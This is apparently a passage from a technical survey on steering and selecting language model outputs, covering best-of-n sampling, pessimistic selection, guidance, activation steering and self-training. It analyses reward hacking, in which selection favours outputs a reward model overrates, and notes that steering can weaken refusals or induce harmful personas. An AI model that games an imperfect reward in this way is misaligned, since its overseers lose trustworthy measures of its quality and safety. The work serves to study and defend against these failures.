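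The method's accuracy depends on a formula fitted to the model's activations, and some of the activations the method generates may not correspond to any real prompt. As in Wu and Hilton's work, the tests covered only single tokens in models with up to four layers, so it is unknown how well the method would estimate the risk of a harmful paragraph from a large model.

#### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

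Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a set too large for a developer to test. They first measure the probability p of a harmful output for each prompt in a smaller test set. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest prompts rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger sets.

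Suppose −ln p is at most 12 for the riskiest 1% of prompts and at most 8 for the riskiest 0.1%. The value falls by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the next two tenfold increases should lower it to 5.3 and then 3.6, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a p of about 3%.

In the main test, the harmful output was a specific sentence about making a dangerous chemical or biological substance. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of that output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

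The forecasts assume that the pattern among the ten riskiest test prompts also holds for even riskier prompts, and that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may instead adapt their prompts to the model.

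## Choosing the best of n samples

Repeated sampling can produce a good answer among many worse ones, and best-of-n sampling is a way to pick it out. The method draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It scores finished texts, so it doesn't need to compute a lookahead factor, and the model that writes the texts needs no further training. But the reward model measures quality imperfectly, so drawing more outputs also makes it more likely that one of them is a bad output with a high score.

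### What selection does to the probabilities

Suppose no two different outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them score lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the best of them is y:

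P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula to work out how far selection moves a model from its ordinary behaviour.

In the toy model, suppose the true order of quality from worst to best is *by*, *ay*, *ax*, *bx*. The reward model gives the same order, except that it wrongly ranks *by* best. F is then 0.30 for *ay*, 0.60 for *ax*, 0.96 for *bx* and 1 for *by*. With n = 4, the probability of *bx* doubles from 0.36 to 0.96⁴ − 0.60⁴ = 0.72, and the probability of *by* rises from 0.04 to 1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15.

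Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most n, because the program can return only what it has drawn. If a model produces a harmful reply once in a million draws, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, even if the reward model always scores it highest.

### Win rate and KL divergence

The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that the selected output beats a single ordinary draw, with a tie counting as half a win. If scores never tie, there is a short way to compute it. Put the n candidates and the ordinary draw together. Each of these n + 1 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so one of the n candidates has it with probability

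n / (n + 1)

The win rate is 0.80 for n = 4, 0.94 for n = 16 and 0.98 for n = 64, so most of the gain comes from the first few samples. Ties lower the win rate, which is 0.76 for n = 4 in the toy model, where two draws are often the same string.

The KL divergence from ordinary sampling has a similarly simple formula when every single output is very improbable. Let u be the share of ordinary draws that an output beats. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

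KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n of 4, 16 and 64, the formula gives 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. It exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If δ is one in a billion, as it can easily be for a long answer, the difference at n = 64 is less than 0.00001 nats.

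The bound is loose when samples often repeat the same output. With two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as n increases. When Beirami and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned Gemma model for the capital of France, the bound was already well above their better estimates at around n = 20.

The true KL divergence can also level off and then rise again. In one of their examples, a model has five possible outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence barely changes over a wide range of n, then climbs as n approaches 10,000 and that output begins to appear. A developer who sees no change between n = 100 and n = 1,000 therefore can't assume a larger n is safe.

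An alternative is rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until a sample reaches a minimum score. If a share w of ordinary draws reaches the minimum, this takes 1/w draws on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence of −ln w. With w = 1/4, it uses four draws on average and wins 0.875 of the time, compared with 0.80 for best-of-4, but its KL divergence is 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. Lowering the minimum until the divergence is also 0.64 reduces the win rate to 0.74. Best-of-n therefore changes the model's behaviour less for the same win rate, while rejection sampling has a higher win rate for the same average number of draws.

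### Reward hacking by selection

These win rates use the reward model's own scores. The result can be very different when true quality decides, as in the toy model with its overrated *by*:

| n | Share of *by* | Win rate by the reward model's scores | Win rate by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 48% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 93% | 0.97 | 0.08 |

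At first, selection helps because the reward model is right about most strings. Beyond n = 4, the growing share of *by* outweighs this benefit, and by n = 16 the selected output is worse than an ordinary draw. The reward model's scores keep improving, so they don't reveal the decline. Yet this reward model is fairly accurate by ordinary standards. It misjudges only pairs in which exactly one string is *by*, and these make up 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 7.7%, of random pairs.

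Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one fixed reward model as the measure of true quality and trained other reward models on its preferences, so they could measure both scores. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), Gao and colleagues found that when selection uses the true reward, the improvement grows with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When selection uses an imperfect reward, moving further from the original model can make the outputs worse.

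In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained small reward models on up to 80,000 preference pairs, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these reward models, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. With others, it fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

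The same pattern appears when a program checks the answers. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and four reward models chose among up to 1,024 answers. Accuracy typically rose at first, then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. The quality of the reward model matters a great deal. Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and performance with the weak one fell at large n.

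Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows, but this is too strong as stated. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of outputs are bad, the top 0.1% are bad except for the top one in a million, and the rest are good. Best-of-n then returns a good output 50% of the time for n = 1, 99% for n = 10, 1% for n = 5,000 and nearly always for n = 10 million. A single peak is guaranteed if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, as in the toy model. Many reward models plausibly fit this description, but finding a peak doesn't show that it is the only one.

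### The coverage coefficient

How much damage a reward model's errors can do depends on how far the desired outputs are from what the model usually writes. The coverage coefficient measures this distance. For a target distribution, it is

C = average of target(y) / model(y), over outputs y drawn from the target

C is 1 if the target is the model's own distribution, and it grows as the target favours outputs that the model rarely writes.

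For exact conditioning on an event E, such as "the string ends in *x*", the coefficient has a simple value. The target gives every output in E its original probability divided by P(E), so the ratio is 1/P(E) for every output the target can produce, and therefore

C = 1 / P(E)

C is also the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs. In the toy model, C is 1/0.66, or about 1.5, for strings that end in *x*, and 1/0.04, or 25, for *by* alone.

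Other targets can have uneven ratios. If the target gives *by* a probability of 20% and keeps the other three strings in their usual proportions, the ratio is 5 for *by* and 0.83 for the others, so C is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.83 = 1.67. The largest ratio, 5, is called the uniform coverage coefficient. The two coefficients are equal for exact conditioning, but for other targets the uniform one can be much larger.

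### How a small average error becomes a large one

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use the coverage coefficient to determine how well any selection method can do. They measure the reward model's error as ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true reward over the language model's ordinary outputs. Regret is the average true reward of the target distribution minus that of the selected outputs.

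A reward model's average error can be small on ordinary outputs but large on the outputs that selection favours. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about three of the toy strings and scores *by* one point too high. Its average squared error is only 0.04, but a selector that always returns *by* gets an error of one point every time. In general, the average error under a target is at most √(C × ε²), and this example reaches that limit, since √(25 × 0.04) = 1.

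Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can avoid this problem in every case. For any method and any coverage coefficient C of at least 16 that the model allows, there are a true reward, a reward model and a target for which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's typical error is 0.02, so ε² is 0.0004. With C = 100, the regret can be at least 0.05. With C = 10,000, which corresponds to conditioning on a one-in-10,000 event, it can be at least 0.5, half the full range of rewards. More samples can't remove this limit, because the program can use only the reward model's scores, and the same scores are compatible with different true rewards.

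Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, its regret is at most

C × ln(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because good outputs become more likely among the candidates. The second term rises, because selection gives more weight to the reward model's errors. At the best n, the regret is about the cube root of C × ε², again leaving out logarithms. If C × ε² is 0.001, the cube root is 0.10 and the square root is 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n is this much worse than the square root, whatever n the user picks. But if the largest ratio between target and model is also small, a well-chosen n brings best-of-n close to the square root.

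### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-n, the number of samples also determines how strongly the program trusts high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for a distribution in which each output's original probability is multiplied by a weight:

weight(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β)

The user sets β, and a larger value keeps the result closer to the original model. The program draws n outputs and uses their scores to find the cutoff λ that makes the new probabilities sum to one. It then considers the outputs in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. For scores between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β, however many samples the program draws. The corresponding limit in best-of-n is n.

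Suppose the toy reward model gives *ay*, *ax*, *bx* and *by* scores of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is about 0.40, and the weights are 0, 0.51, 2.01 and 3.01. Even with unlimited samples, the program returns *bx* 73% of the time and *by* 12%. Measured by true quality, its win rate is 0.67, slightly above the 0.65 that best-of-n reaches at its best n. A poor choice of β can still ruin the result, since at 0.008 or below the program with unlimited samples always returns *by*.

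With the right β, the method's regret is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), which is the best possible up to that constant. The right β depends on C and ε, which a user normally doesn't know, so β needs some tuning.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a small reward model, OASST, scored the answers, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while pessimistic selection kept improving. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single draw when Phi-3-Mini generated the answers.

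| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

This comparison favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but kept n fixed at 8,192. Even so, only the OASST difference clearly exceeds the margins of error. The results are good evidence that the method protects against an n that is far too large, but weak evidence that it beats best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n.

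Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because an answer on GSM8K is either right or wrong. The natural target is then the model's own distribution conditioned on a right answer, which makes the two coverage coefficients equal. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage under finer measures of quality, such as whether each step of a proof is correct.

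In the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, pessimistic selection avoided the fall in accuracy but stopped improving early, even when the reward model was good enough to make more selection worthwhile.

### Judging by win rate instead

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n more favourably than the earlier paper did, which Block also co-wrote. The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because they measure different things.

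| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the model's ordinary outputs |
| Reward model's error | Average squared error of its scores | Share of random pairs it ranks wrongly, with half weight for errors about ties |
| Distance to the target | Coverage coefficient | Target probability in excess of M times the model's |
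| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall short of the best possible result | Best possible, up to a logarithmic factor |

Sriraman and Block argue that their measures are closer to practice. People usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of outputs, which contain no numerical true reward. Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which output is returned.

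Their analysis bounds the regret in win rate by about n times the share of misjudged pairs, plus a term for how hard the target is to reach with n samples. For exact conditioning on E, the excess in the table is 1 − M × P(E), or zero once M reaches 1/P(E), so n again has to be somewhat larger than 1/P(E). A matching lower bound shows that no selection method can do much better on these measures in every case.

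The cases where best-of-n fails in the earlier paper involve rare outputs with unusually high true reward. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and all the others have rewards between 0 and 0.1. A method that never returns the rare output has an average reward at least 0.9 lower than one that always does. But if it returns an output from the top 1%, it still beats nearly every ordinary draw, so its win rate is only about 0.01 lower.

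The right measure depends on the use. Win rate suits a chat assistant whose users prefer one reply to another by modest amounts. It is a poor guide to safety, because a dangerous reply that loses a comparison counts the same as a slightly dull one that loses. A developer who worries about rare but very bad outputs has more reason to rely on the analysis of average reward. When outputs are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and well-tuned best-of-n does well on both.

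Reward hacking remains possible under either measure if n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that avoids the decline by drawing n outputs and returning a random one from the top n/M by score. As n grows, its output distribution approaches the model's exact conditional distribution given a score in the top 1/M. With M = 2.5, the toy program approaches 90% *bx* and 10% *by*, with a true win rate of 0.74. The user still has to choose M, and with M = 25 the program would return almost nothing but *by*. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when users don't need protection from a large n.

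### Softer choices

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives an ordinary sample from the model. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the model's distribution with each text's probability multiplied by exp(score/λ) and rescaled. Of all distributions with the same average score, this limit has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Computing it token by token would require a sum over all continuations, like the lookahead factor, but soft best-of-n needs only finished samples.

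*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the ideal distribution from the sampled one is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. A smaller λ selects more strongly but needs many more samples to reach the same bound. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 nats takes 14 samples for λ = 0.5 and 367 for λ = 0.2.

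Soft best-of-n helps when the reward model is wrong mainly about the responses it scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and true reward for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the best λ had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Their variant, Best-of-Poisson, chooses the number of samples at random around a set average. It comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal distribution when scores are spread evenly, and has only one setting to tune.

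Hsu and colleagues instead adjust the rule for each prompt, based on how the highest scores are spread. Their method moves towards the linear weights of pessimistic selection when many outputs score close to the maximum, and towards the exponential weights of soft best-of-n when high scores are rare. In their tests, it reached higher accuracy than pessimistic selection and avoided the later drop in accuracy of best-of-n. However, the estimate of the spread is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and the method has its own settings to tune.

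### How to choose n

The number of samples, n, has to be large enough that a good output is likely to appear and small enough that an overrated one is unlikely to. If each sample is good with probability g and overrated with probability h, n has to be at least about 1/g and well below 1/h. In the toy model, the good output *bx* appears about once in three draws and the overrated output *by* once in 25, and the best n is 4. If good and overrated outputs are equally rare and the overrated ones score higher, the chance of returning a good output never exceeds about 25% for any n, because an n large enough to make a good output likely makes an overrated one just as likely. The remedy in that case is a better reward model, or a language model that writes good outputs more often.

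Nobody knows g and h in advance, so the practical way to choose n is to measure true quality on some outputs. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues for choosing n, needs outputs with both reward model scores and true scores. The true scores can come from people or from a stronger model that would cost too much to run on every output.

One such set is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n. Rank m outputs for a prompt by the reward model's score, from lowest to highest. If someone picks n of them at random, the one ranked k is the best of the n with probability

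C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) counts combinations, as in the pass@k formula. Weighting the true scores by these probabilities gives the expected true quality of best-of-n. For m = 10 and n = 3, the top output has a weight of 0.30 and the second a weight of 0.23. The user can average these estimates over prompts and pick the n where they peak, though the best n for a single prompt may differ.

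The sample also limits how large an n the user can justify. If none of 1,000 outputs is overrated, the true rate of overrated outputs could be as high as 0.3%, by the same rule that applies to rare harmful outputs. At that rate, best-of-64 would have an overrated output among its candidates 17% of the time. Best-of-4 would have one only about 1% of the time, and its win rate by the reward model's scores would already be up to 0.80.

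## Steering tokens and activations

Steering changes a text while the model is generating it, by adjusting either the next-token probabilities or the network's internal activations, whereas best-of-n chooses among finished texts. Steering can take far less computation than drawing many samples, but each steered token becomes part of the prefix for everything after it, so small errors can accumulate.

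### Learning the lookahead factor

The lookahead factor needed for exact sampling is usually too hard to compute, but a developer can train a second network to estimate it. The developer has the model complete many partial texts, records which completions meet the condition, and trains the network to predict from the partial text whether its completion will meet the condition. Two early methods of this kind are FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) and controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2024).

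If the estimates are exact, the samples follow the correct conditional distribution. In the toy model with the condition "ends in *x*", the true factors are 0.5 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*, and *b* should come first 55% of the time. If the network estimates 0.8 for *a* but is right about *b*, the weights are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for *a* and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for *b*, and *b* comes first only 43% of the time. If both estimates were too high by the same proportion, rescaling the weights would cancel the error.

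*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how such errors accumulate. Its model picks each letter at random from A, B and C, and the condition forbids C, so each letter should be A with probability 50%. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is A, the program writes A with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. The total variation distance (TV) from the exact distribution grows from 0.02 for one letter to about 0.19 for 100, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

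At first, this error grows with the square root of the length. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound that grows at the same rate when every step is equally inaccurate. The theorem requires bounded rewards, so it doesn't cover hard conditions, which give some texts zero probability.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't build up if the estimates happen to be the exact lookahead factors for a slightly different target. But nothing in ordinary training makes a network's estimates consistent in this way.

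#### Deleting tokens

At each step, Rohatgi and colleagues' own method, VGB, either adds a token or deletes the last one. It weights adding a token by the model's probability for that token times the estimate for the longer text, and it weights deleting by the estimate for the current text.

In the toy model with the wrong estimate of 0.8, the program still starts with *a* too often. But after *a*, the weight is 0.8 for deleting and 0.5 for adding *x*, so the program deletes *a* 62% of the time. After *b*, both weights are 0.9. If the program runs for long enough, the finished strings are *ax* 45% of the time and *bx* 55%. These proportions are correct despite the wrong estimate because the program checks finished strings against the real condition.

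The number of steps needed for this accuracy grows roughly with H³ for a text of H tokens, or with H² in an improved version. Even the improved version could take around a million steps for a 1,000-token text. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished text, which is faster but brings back some of the bias. In the toy example, stopping there would give *bx* 49% of the time. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than plain reweighting did, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but it did no better on the types of data in the test cases.

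#### Filtering by a threshold

A developer who mainly wants safe replies may prefer a method that leaves most replies unchanged. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a reply will end up safe, block every token that would lower that probability below a threshold c, and sample from the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities.

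With exact estimates, the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt. For a prompt where the original is safe with probability p, the share of safe replies that the filter would interrupt is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

If p is 0.99, the limit is about 1% for c = 0.5 and 9% for c = 0.9. In the toy model, if "safe" means ending in *x*, a threshold of 0.6 blocks *a* at the start. Every output is then *bx*, and the filter has removed *ax*, which makes up 45% of the safe strings. The outputs are safe, but their distribution is far from the exact conditional distribution, which the method doesn't aim to match.

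Many related methods multiply each token's probability by exp(λ × estimate), so every error in the estimate changes the probabilities. With λ = 10 and errors of up to 0.1, the TV at a single step can reach 0.46. With a filter, an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold, which can happen often when many tokens are close to it. The limit on interruptions also assumes exact estimates, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe replies.

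### Contrasting two prompts

Another method needs no second network. It runs the same model with and without a prompt and exaggerates the difference. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted this from image generation. With strength s, the score of each token is

log P(token | text) + s × [log P(token | prompt, text) − log P(token | text)]

The program converts the scores into probabilities. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and a larger s amplifies the prompt's effect. The user can also replace the unprompted run with one that uses a negative prompt, which describes what the text should avoid.

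By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets measures how strongly a token suggests the prompt. Setting s = 2 counts this evidence twice, so the resulting distribution needn't match any real condition. In the earlier example with two writers, Ben starts with *b* 80% of the time, and the plain toy model does so 40% of the time. If the prompt says that Ben is the writer, guidance with s = 2 gives *b* a weight of 0.8²/0.4 = 1.6 and *a* a weight of 0.2²/0.6 = 0.067, so *b* comes first 96% of the time. No evidence about the writer could produce this, because even Ben writes *b* first only 80% of the time.

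Guidance also rescales the probabilities at each step, so it doesn't sample from the distribution you would get by applying the same formula to whole strings. That distribution gives *b* 94% of the time. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in image generators.

The difference can be much larger in real text. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who were both. They multiplied GPT-2's next-token probabilities under the two prompts and collected 200 completions. This gave too much probability to phrases like "a great guy", because generic words are likely at each step under both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured answers like "Carl Sagan".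 The whole-text scores correlated at 0.958 with those from a prompt asking for a "physicist and author", compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to approximate the whole-text version, but this isn't always worth the extra computation. When *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) combined next-token probabilities from several lines of reasoning, a similar correction mostly changed the wording of the answers.

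Guidance can be useful even when it matches no exact condition. With s = 1.5, Sanchez and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. Strong guidance also worsened answers to math problems. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applied guidance to system prompts and added a rule against tokens that are very unlikely under the normal prompt. This worked well but moved the method further from its probabilistic interpretation. Guidance also nearly doubles the computation because it runs the model twice. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few language model systems use it.

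### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations during generation. A common way to find a steering direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record its activations at one layer. Subtracting the first set's average activation from the second's gives a vector that points from the first set towards the second. A program then adds m times this vector to the activations at that layer as the model generates text. A negative m steers the opposite way.

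Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect this to the view of prompts as evidence. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a behaviour. In their equation, steering and examples in the prompt add up:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples, and a and γ set the effects of steering and of the examples. If α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds depend linearly on the activations, so adding the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. They therefore describe steering as changing the model's prior belief. This description is partly a matter of interpretation, since a fixed piece of extra evidence would have the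 same effect.

Suppose α is 0, so that every example counts equally. If b is −4 and each example adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the probability of the behaviour starts at 1.8% and reaches 50% after eight examples. A steering shift of +2 reduces the number needed to four. If α were 0.5 and the unsteered model still needed eight examples, the same shift would reduce the number to two.

The same shift in log-odds can have a large or small effect on the probability. A shift of +2 raises the probability from 1.8% to 12% with no examples, and from 50% to 88% after eight examples. A prompt that has little effect by itself may therefore change a steered model's behaviour abruptly.

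Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 examples answered in character. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements, so always answering "yes" would score 50%.

The equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, and a correlation of 0.97 with the number of examples needed to reach 50%. The overall fit was about as good for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. This is strong evidence that the two effects add together in these tests. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation's four constants to average answers, separately for each persona. The equation may not predict the response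 to a particular question or the content of a long reply.

The equation also holds only over a limited range. When the steering was too strong, the answers approached 50% yes and 50% no, even after many examples. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

### Side effects and plain prompting

Prompting is the natural comparison for steering, since it can often produce the same behaviour without access to the model's internals. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two small Gemma 2 models express a given concept while still answering the user's request. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model on 50 concepts, scored from 0 to 2 by another model. Losses are relative to the unsteered model.

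| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a larger model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR (trained direction, varying strength) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| DiffMean (difference between averages) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly but also made replies much less relevant. Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, which also covered knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. On both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt also had larger side effects overall. The results for the fixed template show that the quality of the prompt also matters. Methods trained on English were often worse in other languages. DiffMean's loss in relevance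 rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while the written prompt's rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar drawback. Steering gave an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. But steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits and misaligned behaviour, and did much worse when the model had to imitate public figures. A direction can apparently strengthen a general tendency but can't easily supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person.

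Steering one behaviour often changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They tested pairs of behaviours, steering one and measuring the other, and found a significant effect in 33% to 50% of pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse.

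The side effects weren't always symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. This limits a common safety check, which compares the angles between steering directions. The angle between two directions is the same whichever one is used to steer, so it can't predict opposite effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. A steering direction nearly at right angles to the refusal direction can therefore still weaken refusals.

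Ong and colleagues instead estimated how later layers would transform the added vector, using only text from the unsteered model. Their estimates correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the large effects they flagged. The estimates can help a developer decide what to test, but they're too inaccurate to replace the tests.

### Target frequencies and hard constraints

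Activation steering can't guarantee how often a behaviour occurs, because the effect of a fixed shift depends on the activations each prompt produces before steering. A developer can choose a strength that gives the desired average frequency over a set of test prompts, but the same strength may give a different average on other prompts.

Steering can't guarantee a hard constraint either. At log-odds of +6, about 1 output in 400 still lacks the behaviour, and stronger steering may damage the text before it removes the remaining failures. If a program can check the constraint, it can reject every text that fails. Importance sampling can then correct the frequencies of the valid texts, unless steering has made some kinds of valid text very rare.

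## Fine-tuning on a model's own outputs

Selecting and steering outputs take extra computation every time a model generates text. Fine-tuning moves that computation into training. A developer samples many outputs, keeps those that meet a condition and trains the model to predict them. Ordinary sampling should then produce more outputs that meet the condition.

### How a condition gets into the weights

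Supervised training moves a model's next-token probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 strings from the toy model and keeps those that end in *x*, about 300 copies of *ax* and 360 of *bx*. Since *b* comes first in 360 of these 660 strings, training on them raises its first-token probability from 0.40 to 0.55. This matches the exact conditional distribution because the developer collected the data by rejection sampling. The trained model samples the first letter with the correct probability without computing a lookahead factor, and each valid string takes one draw instead of an average of 1.5.

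Training also copies any bias in the data. If the developer generates the strings by blocking *y*, 60% of them are *ax* and 40% are *bx*. The trained model's strings then always end in *x*, but only 40% of them start with *b*.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) describes this method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as widely used, including as preparation for reinforcement learning. When the training set covers many prompts, filtering also changes how often each prompt appears. If a model solves one problem in half its attempts and another in 1%, a hundred attempts at each yield about 50 examples for the easy problem and one for the hard one. Keeping the same number of examples per problem corrects this, but a problem with no successes still contributes no examples.

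Filtering again for strings that end in *x* has no effect once the model always ends in *x*, but repeated best-of-n selection keeps changing the distribution. In the earlier example with the overrated string *by*, training on best-of-4 outputs raises that string's share of outputs from 4% to 15%. Picking the best of four from the trained model is then equivalent to picking the best of 16 from the original, so a second round raises the share to 48%. Reward hacking can therefore build up over several rounds even if n is small in each.

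### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model from starting model)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible model under this objective has the distribution

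target(text) = P(text) × exp(reward(text)/β) / Z

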